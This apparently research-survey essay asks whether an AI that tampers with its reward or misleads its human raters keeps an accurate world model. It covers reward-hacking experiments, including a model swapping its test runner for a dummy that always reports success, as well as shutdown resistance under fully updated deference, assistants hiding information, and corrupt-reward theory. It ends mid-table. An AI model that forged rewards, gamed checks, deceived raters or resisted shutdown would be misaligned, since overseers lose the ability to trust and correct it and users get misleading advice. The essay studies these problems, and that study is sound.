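Cohen doesn't think these hold for every agent. The third probably fails for a chess program, because "I get rewarded for winning" is a far simpler explanation than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess. The second fails for an agent Cohen designed to violate it.

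An interviewer asked whether developers could block the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that if they did this by pressing a button, the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. He thought enough training of this kind might make the camera explanation too complicated for the agent to consider, but he didn't know whether this would work.

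In this thought experiment, tampering makes the agent's world model more accurate, because the piece of paper corrects a false belief or settles an open question. The agent would also have to keep learning after it took control of the camera. Cohen expects it to keep reducing even very small risks, for example by lowering the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. It would need to know about comets that might hit the camera and people who might switch it off.

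This gives the agent a reason to be accurate only about things that could affect its reward, and whether a drug works might not be one of them. An agent that had secured its reward could let much of its medical knowledge go out of date without losing anything it values.

The argument also assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. Turner (2022) objects in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training an agent with reward doesn't generally produce an agent that wants reward. Reward makes the agent more likely to repeat the decisions that led to it. If a developer rewards a robot for putting away rubbish, training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn that a button produces the reward and still not want to press it. It may even avoid the button, since pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and make the robot less likely to put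 away rubbish in future.

Mathematical results guarantee that some learning algorithms find the policy with the most reward. Turner argues that these results don't apply to realistic agents, because an agent would have to explore too widely for them to hold. An agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

Others disagree about how far the objection extends. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, notes that the pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's essay focuses on *policy-gradient* methods, which directly adjust how likely a network is to take each action, and leaves open how pretraining affects the argument. Pretraining matters for language models because it exposes them to text about reward before they are trained with rewards. Reward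 training could therefore strengthen an existing tendency to think about reward.

Turner's objection weakens Cohen's prediction that advanced agents will seize control of their reward, but it does less to weaken the claim that tampering requires knowledge. A system that misleads raters to protect its developer's sales needs to know much the same things about the trials as one that misleads them to gain approval.

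### Tracking with a second instrument

In the earlier tracking example, the system's error variance grew without limit after it lost its only measurements. A second source of information changes that result. Suppose the system receives both the human signal, with an error variance of 1, and a reading from a physical instrument, with an error variance of 4, and that the two errors are independent.

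The system combines the two by adding the inverses of their variances. This gives 1/1 + 1/4 = 1.25, so together they are as good as one measurement with a variance of 1/1.25 = 0.8. The quantity still changes by a random amount with a variance of 1 each day. For a daily measurement with variance *R*, the system's error variance *P* settles where:

P² + P − R = 0, so P = (√(1 + 4R) − 1) / 2

When the system uses both sources, *R* is 0.8 and *P* is 0.52. If it forges the human signal and relies on the instrument alone, *R* is 4 and *P* is 1.56. Its typical error rises from about 0.7 to about 1.25 but does not keep growing, and the system remains well calibrated if it reports the larger variance.

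A system that tampers with feedback can keep an accurate world model if it knows which readings it forged. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar agent that tries to learn which reward function the user intended and ignores data from sources it knows to be untrustworthy. They add that the agent needs a correct model of how the data was produced. An agent that assumes people gave the feedback more or less rationally would misinterpret feedback it had corrupted.

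The result is worse if the system forgets about the forgery, or if an earlier version did the forging and left no record. Suppose it treats exact echoes of its own predictions as human measurements, and gives them the usual weight alongside the real instrument:

| What the system receives | Actual error variance | Variance it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Real human signal and instrument | 0.52 | 0.52 |
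| Forged human signal, which it ignores, and instrument | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Forged human signal, which it trusts, and instrument | 3.36 | 0.52 |

In the last case, the system's 95% interval of ±1.4 contains the true value only about 56% of the time. The instrument still keeps the error from growing without limit.

A system that falsifies feedback loses no accuracy if it reads each genuine human measurement before overwriting it and uses the original for its own estimate. Its error variance stays at 0.52. The same is true if it adds 3 to every reading, because it can subtract the 3. This isn't possible when the system manipulates people, because the unmanipulated reading never exists. Even if the assistant discounts what its raters say about the drug, it can't recover what they would have said if they had known about the third trial.

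How much a system loses also depends on how accurate its instrument is. If the instrument's error variance were 100 instead of 4, the system's error variance would settle at about 9.5. For drugs, a well-run trial is often a better instrument than the raters.

### Can a neural network keep two sets of books?

The second position requires an AI to produce false signals while keeping true beliefs, much as a dishonest business might keep false books for the tax office and accurate ones for its owner. One objection is that a system trained by gradient descent can't do this. Gradient descent adjusts a network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, the size and direction of these adjustments depend on the reward, so a network that forges its reward also changes its own weights.

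In a simple policy-gradient method, each answer changes the weights roughly as follows:

change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × ∇ log π(answer)

Here π(answer) is the probability that the network gives that answer, and the last term is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. Suppose the assistant writes two misleading answers and two honest ones, and informed raters would score them 0, 0, 1 and 1. The average is 0.5, so training would make the honest answers more likely. If the assistant swaps the scores, training makes the misleading answers more likely instead, and the network can't get the high reward without this change.

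But not every forgery has this effect. If the assistant gives all four answers a score of 1, each reward equals the average and the formula leaves the weights unchanged. The assistant's knowledge might go out of date, but the forged scores wouldn't overwrite it. Forgery also has no effect on the weights if it happens after training ends. And an agent that can write files may keep accurate records in them, which training doesn't alter.

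Even when forged rewards change the weights, they don't directly train the network to believe anything. The formula makes a rewarded answer more likely, whatever the network represents as true. If the assistant produces its misleading answer by working out which trial would worry the raters, training may strengthen that reasoning and the knowledge of the trial it relies on. But if the assistant can earn the same reward by always writing "the drug works", training may strengthen that habit instead, and the knowledge may fade because the network no longer uses it.

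So a system trained on corrupted rewards could keep an accurate world model separate from its model of what earns reward, but it won't necessarily do so. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models trained on approval do.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) offers indirect evidence that one network can support both honest and dishonest behaviour. The experimenters identified a direction in a model's internal activity associated with *reward hacking*, getting a high reward without doing the intended task. Pushing the activity in that direction while the model wrote short stories made it less honest. Pushing the other way made it more honest, but the effect was smaller. This technique leaves the weights unchanged, so the model's honest behaviour returns when the pushing stops. Retraining on forged rewards would change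 the weights, so the result doesn't show that a model retrained this way would keep its knowledge.

### Experiments on reward hacking

Reward hacking includes tampering, but also cheating that leaves the reward process alone, such as copying the expected output of a programming test. Denison and colleagues studied how such cheating leads to tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models in a series of environments that offered more and more opportunities to game the reward. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do.

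*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews that experiment and reports that the models did this in less than 1% of trials. Neither retraining them not to game the reward nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The review describes the sequence of environments as artificial and leaves open whether models would behave this way under more natural conditions.

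In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to hack in the company's own coding environments also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users in unrelated tests. The researchers had first told the models about possible hacks, in prompts or by training them on invented documents. They reduced the problem by preventing the hacking, making safety training more varied, or using *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in that setting.

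Later experiments with openly available models have found less of this. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic experiment with four models. The models often learned to hack, but their behaviour in other tests varied. One framed a colleague in 65% of the trials that tested for this, but its average rate of bad behaviour across six tests was 12.8%. In one version of the experiment, the largest model behaved better after training than before.

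In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov didn't tell their two models about any hacks in advance. Both models discovered hacks and used some of them in unfamiliar environments, but showed almost no other bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general desire for reward. When the researchers told a model in the strongest terms never to hack, it hacked less for a short time and then went back to its earlier rate.

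Many of these hacks would not have worked reliably unless the model understood how the computer would check its work. One model replaced the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success. When asked to write a compression program, a model saved the uncompressed data in a separate file and returned a short string. Its decompression program then read the saved file.

The models' written reasoning sometimes covers the honest solution even when they go on to cheat. GPT-OSS-120b, one of the models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained, usually thought about how to solve the problem and then wrote something like "but we can cheat". In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a model worked on a genuine solution in its reasoning and then submitted a hack that it hadn't mentioned. This happened more often when training penalized the model more heavily for differing from the original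 model. These models evidently could still think about the honest task, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a network computes.

Knowing how to cheat in one setting didn't make Yudelson and Ivanov's models good at understanding other settings. In new environments, the models often tried the first hack they came up with and then gave up, and they sometimes misjudged what would earn reward. In a maze task, they could have found and exploited the file containing the reward function, but they rarely looked for it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models on small grid problems and found that the models could earn high visible rewards while doing badly on hidden safety objectives. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the problem. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a system has an accurate world model.

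Golechha et al. and Yudelson and Ivanov mainly tested how their models behaved, rather than whether hacking had damaged their factual knowledge. Near the end of one of Yudelson and Ivanov's runs, GPT-OSS-120b began to produce random text in a small fraction of its attempts. They discarded that part of the run and suspected a problem with the training settings. To test directly for damage to factual knowledge, researchers could ask a model the same factual questions before and after the training, and compare the results with those of a model trained the same way but with no opportunity to hack.

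## The case that only knowledge of what people want is lost

A clinical trial can show that a drug adds three months of life on average and makes most patients nauseous, but not whether a particular patient would accept that trade-off. After the medical assistant has misled its raters, new trials can still correct its mistakes about the drug. Its mistakes about what patients want are harder to correct because the patients determine the right answer.

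People came to trust thermometers over their own sense of warmth, but they could hardly trust a device over a patient about whether three more months of life are worth the nausea of treatment. To check whether a brain scanner measures what patients want, its makers would have to compare its readings with what patients say and choose.

The third position is that corruption destroys only evidence of what people want. This may overstate the loss, since a language model has also read a great deal about this subject. But people produced that text too. It gets older, and it describes patients in general better than it describes one patient today.

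### Why an agent might need an honest answer

The best formal support for the third position comes from *assistance games*, in which a person and an AI system share a goal that only the person knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind these games: the system's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

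Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a simple case. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the medical assistant can book a course of the drug for a patient. The course is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6 to the patient, depending on how much they mind nausea.

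| What the assistant does | Result if the course is worth +4 | Result if it is worth −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books without asking | +4 | −6 | −1 |
| Doesn't book | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks an informed patient | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| Asks a patient it has misled into agreeing | +4 | −6 | −1 |

Asking an informed patient is best because the patient refuses exactly when the course would be bad. Misleading the patient first brings the average back to −1, the same as not asking.

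More generally, let *U* be the value of the action and π(*U*) the probability that the person allows an action of that value. The advantage of asking over the best alternative is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

For an informed patient, π is 1 when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative, so Δ is 2 − 0 = 2. For a patient who always agrees, Δ is −1 − 0 = −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that asking is never better than the best alternative if the answer doesn't depend on *U*.

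Partial manipulation removes part of the benefit of asking. If a misled patient agrees to a bad course of treatment with probability *m*, asking is worth 2 − 3*m* on average, which is positive when *m* is below two thirds.

This gives the assistant a reason not to corrupt the patient's answer, but only because its objective is to benefit the patient. If it instead earned a point for each recorded consent, it would average half a point from an informed patient and a full point from a misled one.

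### How certainty removes the need to ask

The advantage of asking depends on how unsure the assistant is. The next table varies the probability that the course is worth +4. The last column gives the highest rate of wrong answers, in either direction, at which asking is still worthwhile.

| Chance of +4 | Book without asking | Ask an informed patient | Advantage of asking | Highest tolerable error rate |
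|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| 90% | 3 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 14% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

An assistant that is 99% sure should therefore overrule patients who answer wrongly 2% of the time. Sometimes people would want that. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when people are only partly rational, only an uncertain robot will keep its off switch.

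Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an overly uncertain robot will ask so often that it is no longer useful.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two further problems. The robot may mishear or misinterpret an answer. It may also not value information the way the theorem requires. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome can reasonably refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. An agent that isn't sure it will update its beliefs correctly can also reasonably refuse.

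Even perfectly rational people know only some of what matters to a decision. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which system its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
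|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should agree only when the system is new, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the assistant does better by sometimes not asking, even though it completely shares the person's goal. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the person knows everything the assistant knows. But giving the person only some of the missing information can make the assistant ask less often.

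### An agent that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

This is the basis of an objection known as *fully updated deference*. The article *updated deference*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent uncertain about what people want can do better than let them shut it down. It can observe them until it has learned all it can, and then pursue what it has learned they want. An agent that foresees this would resist shutdown from the start.

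Suppose the assistant can learn whether a patient minds nausea by watching the patient choose between other medicines. It then books the course only when doing so is worth +4, and averages +2 without asking, the same as it would by asking. If a refusal might also lead the patient to switch the assistant off for good, and the assistant expects to be useful later, not asking is better.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-inventor of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the approach. Russell replied that an agent that starts with a reasonable range of hypotheses would remain cautious and keep asking, and would become certain of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out the truth in advance. Yudkowsky answered that the agent stops learning once it expects no further evidence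 to be worth gathering, even if it isn't certain, and that its best estimate by then could be far from what people want.

According to the blog post, the main disagreement is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's mistake in the set of possible reward functions removes the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. People's behaviour is also hard to interpret. The blogger spent a day writing and deleting drafts while frowning, but doubts that this reveals a preference for doing so.

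The objection weakens the case for obedience more than the case for preserving evidence. An agent that plans to learn from patients and then overrule them still needs their reactions to be genuine while it is learning. After that, it no longer needs them to be genuine unless what patients want keeps changing, like the quantity in the earlier tracking example.

### Why a well-meaning assistant might hide things

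An agent that values evidence about what people want might still interfere with what they see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied assistants that share a person's goals exactly, and found three reasons for such an assistant to hide information.

The first reason to hide information is to pass on something that the assistant knows but can't say directly. For example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions will work on the computer, so it removes the others from the list, which helps the person choose better.

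An assistant may also hide information to make a decision easier. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, so a person who reads the summary expects that setting to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, following the formula reward models use for raters' choices. With the summary, the person chooses correctly 98% of the time. With the manual, this falls to 73% when the gap is 1 and rises to 99.9% when it is 7. The average result is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

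The remaining reason is the most awkward for the third position, because the assistant misleads a person in order to learn what the person wants. Suppose the person cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors and only a little about its brand. Two computers are available, and neither has graphics processors. If the assistant reports this truthfully, the person's choice reveals only which brand they prefer. If it mislabels one computer as having graphics processors, the choice reveals the person's preference for graphics processors, which is the one that matters for later jobs.

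These reasons for interfering disappear if the assistant and the person can tell each other everything relevant without spending time or effort. At least one optimal way for them to act then involves no interference. Emmons and colleagues doubt that such communication will always be possible, because people take time to read and may misunderstand.

Interference also has a downside when the person knows something the assistant doesn't. In a simulated game with five products, the assistant did best by hiding four of them when the person chose almost at random, but hiding four wasted knowledge that only the person had when they chose more carefully.

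Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows an assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs when the assistant interferes, though less certain ones. A patient who knows that the assistant always omits trials in which a drug failed can allow for the omission. The raters in the earlier example didn't know the assistant's policy, so they became overconfident.

### When the learner can steer what it learns

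The assistants in these games try to discover a preference that already exists. Other systems can influence what their goal turns out to be as they learn it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when this is possible.

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Success is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker and only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother, because that leads to the goal with the higher reward. They call such a learning process *riggable*.

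A process is *unriggable* if the learner's choices can't change the goal it expects to end up with. This holds if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. But when the parents disagree, the child still determines the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. Let *R* be a possible goal, *h* everything the learner has done and observed, and μ a possible state of the world, including facts about what people want. A process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule P(R | μ) such that:

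P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The world determines the goal, so the learner's actions and observations matter only as evidence about the world. The example meets this condition if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program is given the goal of making that colour win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two goals. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because its goal is then for its opponent to win, and losing is much easier than winning.

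A riggable process can also lead an agent to take actions that are worse by every goal it might have. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the child's goal is, the child will still ask her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points instead of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knew this, but it gave the two goals equal weight until it asked. It learned to avoid both parents and collect the money. It expected to score 4.9 by its own measure, but it scored −0.1 by the goal its parents would have named. An agent with an uninfluenceable goal went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

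The first agent had an accurate world model, including a prediction of what its parents would say, but its learning rule gave that prediction no effect on its goal. So an agent can pursue something other than what people want without being mistaken about what they want.

Designers can make a process uninfluenceable by basing the goal on what people would have said without the agent's influence. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximize whatever someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could forge a message, but it wouldn't learn from the forgery what the real message would have been. If the medical assistant had such a goal, it would lose evidence it needed by misleading its raters.

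The drawback is that designers must get the rule right in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Which moment's wishes count?

Neth notes that the off-switch argument assumes that asking people something doesn't change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped this kind of assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the way a person evaluates outcomes can change over time, and the AI can influence how it changes.

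In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes this at first and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob's new wishes are real, and the AI may predict them perfectly. He would object if the AI tried to change him back.

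Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that relying on a person's original wishes can also go wrong. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he then hates it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose evaluation should count. All of them had serious flaws. Six are shown here:

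| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI converts Bob |
| The person at the end | The AI may manipulate as much as it likes, provided the person finally approves |
| The person at the start | The AI locks in early wishes, or makes Derek miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that path |
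| One version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version, compared with the AI doing nothing | Often the AI can only do nothing |

Better measurement wouldn't solve the problem, which arises even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every version's evaluations exactly. They also point out that the numbers alone can't determine whether an influence is acceptable, since the same figures that describe Bob's conversion could, in a different story, describe a change that most people would welcome.

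In metrology, a reference must come with a date. When the reference is a person's wishes, people also have to decide which date is right, and that is an ethical choice. Once they have chosen, corruption has a clear meaning again. Bob's later ratings are corrupted evidence if the reference is his original wishes, but they are accurate if it is his current wishes, however he came to have those wishes.

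### Evidence of value and definitions of value

The same question arises even when nobody's wishes have changed. Suppose 95% of the misled raters approve of the assistant's answer about the drug, but only 30% would approve if they knew about the missing trial. A system that predicts 95% approval is right if it is predicting how the misled raters respond, but 65 points too high if it is predicting how they would respond if they knew about the trial.

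If approval is *evidence* of whether an answer is good, and a good answer is one that informed raters would approve, the system is off by 65 percentage points. But if approval *defines* a good answer, the system has made no error, because there is no separate standard for its estimate to drift away from. In the same way, the prototype kilogram's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, separates reporting what happens from deciding what counts as harm. In the paper's simulated world, an AI can bring people water, some of it poisoned. A witness, which may be a sensor or another network, reports what happens to each person. The designer defines harm in advance, and the AI can't change the definition. A false report can therefore cause a real error. The drawback is that the AI can't learn from people that the designer's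 definition is wrong.

Balogh also proves that if neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to other people, its training is the same whatever counts as harm. This would apply to a system that had replaced all its human feedback with forged rewards and had no other information about people, so swapping the labels "harmed" and "helped" would not change its training.

In ordinary training on ratings, the developer collects ratings as evidence of what people want, but the training algorithm maximizes the reward model's score. An assistant that misleads its raters can therefore meet its training objective perfectly, while the developer, who wanted patients to get good advice, has an estimate that is 65 points too high.

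## Whether a system can tell a corrupted signal from a changed world

In the tracking examples, a system's calibration depended on whether it could identify the readings it had forged. So the three positions disagree first about whether a system will detect corrupted feedback. People who think a corrupting system loses accuracy expect it not to detect the corruption, while those who think it keeps an accurate world model assume it can recognize bad feedback and rely on something else.

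A simple game shows why recognizing bad feedback is hard. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, describes two buttons, exactly one of which pays a point each round. The player sees only what a reporter says each press paid. For four rounds the reports are accurate, and button M pays while button W doesn't. After that the payouts may swap, the reporter may begin to report the opposite of every result, or both:

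| | Honest reporter | Lying reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Payouts stay the same | Reports still favour M | Reports now favour W |
| Payouts swap | Reports now favour W | Reports still favour M |

If the reports flip, the player can't tell whether the payouts swapped or the reporter began to lie. Playing longer doesn't help, because the reports in every later round would be the same either way. Reports that don't flip are ambiguous too, since a swap and a lie together would cancel out.

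The medical assistant's ratings have the same problem. Raters may start to prefer answers that recommend the drug because a new trial gave them a good reason or because the assistant misled them, and the ratings could be identical in both cases.

### Why more of the same feedback doesn't help

The game is a small case of the *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), two years before the work on tampering described earlier. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probabilities of where each action leads, and a reward for each state. The corrupt version gives each state *s* a true reward *R*(*s*) between 0 and 1, and a function *C*_s that turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

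observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

A household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. *Regret* measures how much less true reward an agent earns than one that knew everything from the start would.

Everitt and colleagues prove a *no free lunch theorem*. If every set of true rewards and every kind of corruption is possible, no policy's worst-case regret is less than half the maximum. The proof goes as follows:

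1. Take any world with true rewards *R* and corruption *C*. Build its mirror image, in which the true rewards are R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and the corruption is C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).
2. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, because C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)).
3. A policy depends only on what the agent observes, so the agent behaves the same way in both worlds. If it earns a total of *G* over *t* steps in the first world, it earns *t* − *G* in the mirror image.
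4. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the first world. The highest possible total in the mirror image is then *t* − *m*.
5. The agent's regret is *M* − *G* in the first world and (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m* in the mirror image. These add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is (*M* − *m*)/2 or more.
6. Now choose the first world so that *M* − *m* is as large as possible. That is the maximum regret, and every policy has at least half of it in one of the two worlds.

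Suppose someone plays the two-button game for 100 rounds after the reports flip, with possible scores from 0 to 100. A player who trusts the reports earns 100 points if the reporter is honest and 0 if the reporter is lying. Pressing buttons at random earns about 50 either way, and no strategy guarantees more.

The theorem is about whether the agent can learn what is good, not how the world works. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, and nothing stops it from learning where its actions lead. It could understand the shower perfectly and still not know whether standing in it is worth anything. This fits the position that corruption destroys only knowledge of what people want, but that separation follows from the way they built the model. They leave open what happens if the agent's information about its state can also be corrupt.

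### An agent that wants the true reward

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid the problem by treating the observed reward as evidence of the true reward instead of as something to maximize. This holds even under much more favourable assumptions. They suppose that at most *q* states are corrupt, that the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. If *q* is at least 2, an agent that maximizes its expected true reward can still have nearly the worst possible regret.

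For example, suppose that ten rooms show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of them are corrupt. After visiting every room, the agent settles in the one that shows 1.0. But it would have seen the same numbers if that room were really worth 0.1 and the room showing 0.1 were worth 1.0. In that case it gets 0.9 less than it could have at every step. An agent with different assumptions might prefer another room, but a similar swap would make that choice a bad one too.

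This is a worst case. If the agent gives the swap a probability of 2%, and such swaps do happen 2% of the time, it is well calibrated and is making the best choice available, but it can't find out whether it is in the 2%. Undetectable corruption therefore doesn't necessarily make a system overconfident. Whether it does depends on whether the system's initial assumptions about corruption were right, and the system can't use the rewards to correct those assumptions.

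An agent can also limit the damage without detecting the corruption. A *quantilising* agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, so it is unlikely to end up in a corrupt state if there are only a few. Under the same favourable assumptions, if no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. In a small grid with four good tiles and one corrupt tile, a standard learning algorithm spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and earned an average true reward of 0.009, while quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77.

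### Checking one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If standing in the shower corrupts a robot's reward signal and makes the reward look high, nothing the robot observes elsewhere will contradict this. With *decoupled feedback*, an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another, so the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

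Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with decoupled feedback can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward in one of two ways:

- from at least one state that is known to be safe from corruption, or
- from more than 2*q* states, where at most *q* states are corrupt.

If *q* is 2, the agent needs five observers. Suppose the shower is really worth 0.2, and two corrupt observers report 0.9. The other three report 0.2 and outvote them. With only four observers, two might report 0.2 and two 0.9, and the agent couldn't tell which pair to believe.

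The majority vote fails once three of the five observers report the corrupted value of 0.9. If all five report it, the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. Adding observers helps only if the corruption doesn't reach them. One rater who has read all three trials would be more useful than fifty who know only the assistant's misleading answer, provided the system knows which rater has read them.

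The theorem requires corruption to depend on where the agent is when it makes an observation, not on what it is asking about. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor, but less so for people with a false belief about a drug, who will give wrong answers about it wherever anyone asks them. Everitt and colleagues also assume the corruption is fixed in advance, and list corruption that the agent can influence as an open problem.

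They also apply their result to assistance games. In their example, a robot systematically misreads a person's actions in one of two states, so the person seems to be trying to stay there. The person might like that state, or the robot's perception might be faulty there, and the robot has no observations from the other state that would show which explanation is right. If it considers faulty perception less likely, it stays in the wrong state forever. So even an agent whose only goal is to satisfy someone's preferences can be stuck with a false belief about those preferences.

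### Assumptions that expose corruption or cancel it out

The no free lunch theorem allows every kind of corruption, so ruling some kinds out can make the problem solvable. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true rewards change gradually from one state to the next, while corruption produces sudden jumps. In one of the paper's grids, rewards in neighbouring cells normally differ by no more than 1, but a corrupt corner cell with a true reward of 6 shows 11, next to a cell that shows 7.

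Their algorithm flags cells like this and replaces the reading with a cautious estimate based on other cells. An agent using it earned an average true reward of 64, the same as an agent that saw the true rewards, but needed about twice as much training. An agent that trusted the corrupt readings earned 48. The method wouldn't catch corruption that varies smoothly across similar states, such as when raters overrate every answer about a drug by roughly the same amount.

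An agent may also be able to learn correctly without detecting corruption. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), an agent picks two actions independently at each step, carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other. Suppose the action it carries out tampers with the scores by adding 50 to all of them. The extra 50 points go to whichever action the agent asked about, so on average they don't favour tampering over any other action.

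One experiment tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback score, so the agent can change the score by pushing the blocks. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. The best agent with decoupled approval tampered in 6%, the same as an agent trained with rewards it couldn't affect. A standard agent penalized whenever a separate network detected tampering still tampered in 84% of episodes, because it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

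Decoupled approval relies on corruption changing every score by the same amount, but Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption don't. When the medical assistant misleads its raters, they score answers that recommend the drug higher and answers that warn against it lower. This difference doesn't cancel out, so training would still favour the false claim.

### One verified record

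The two-button game has a much simpler solution. The player knows that a reporter who starts lying lies in every later round, so one independent record of what a single round paid is enough to tell a lying reporter from swapped payouts. If the reporter said that round 5 paid nothing and the record shows the same, the reporter is honest and the payouts have swapped.

Nik Khah tested whether language models would draw this conclusion by asking three of them whether the reporter was honest or lying in 64 versions of the game, each worded four ways. The models had to answer with one letter, without written reasoning. The two pairs of situations with identical reports differed only in the verified record.

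| Model | Lying reporter called a liar | Honest reporter called a liar, payouts unchanged | Honest reporter called a liar, payouts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
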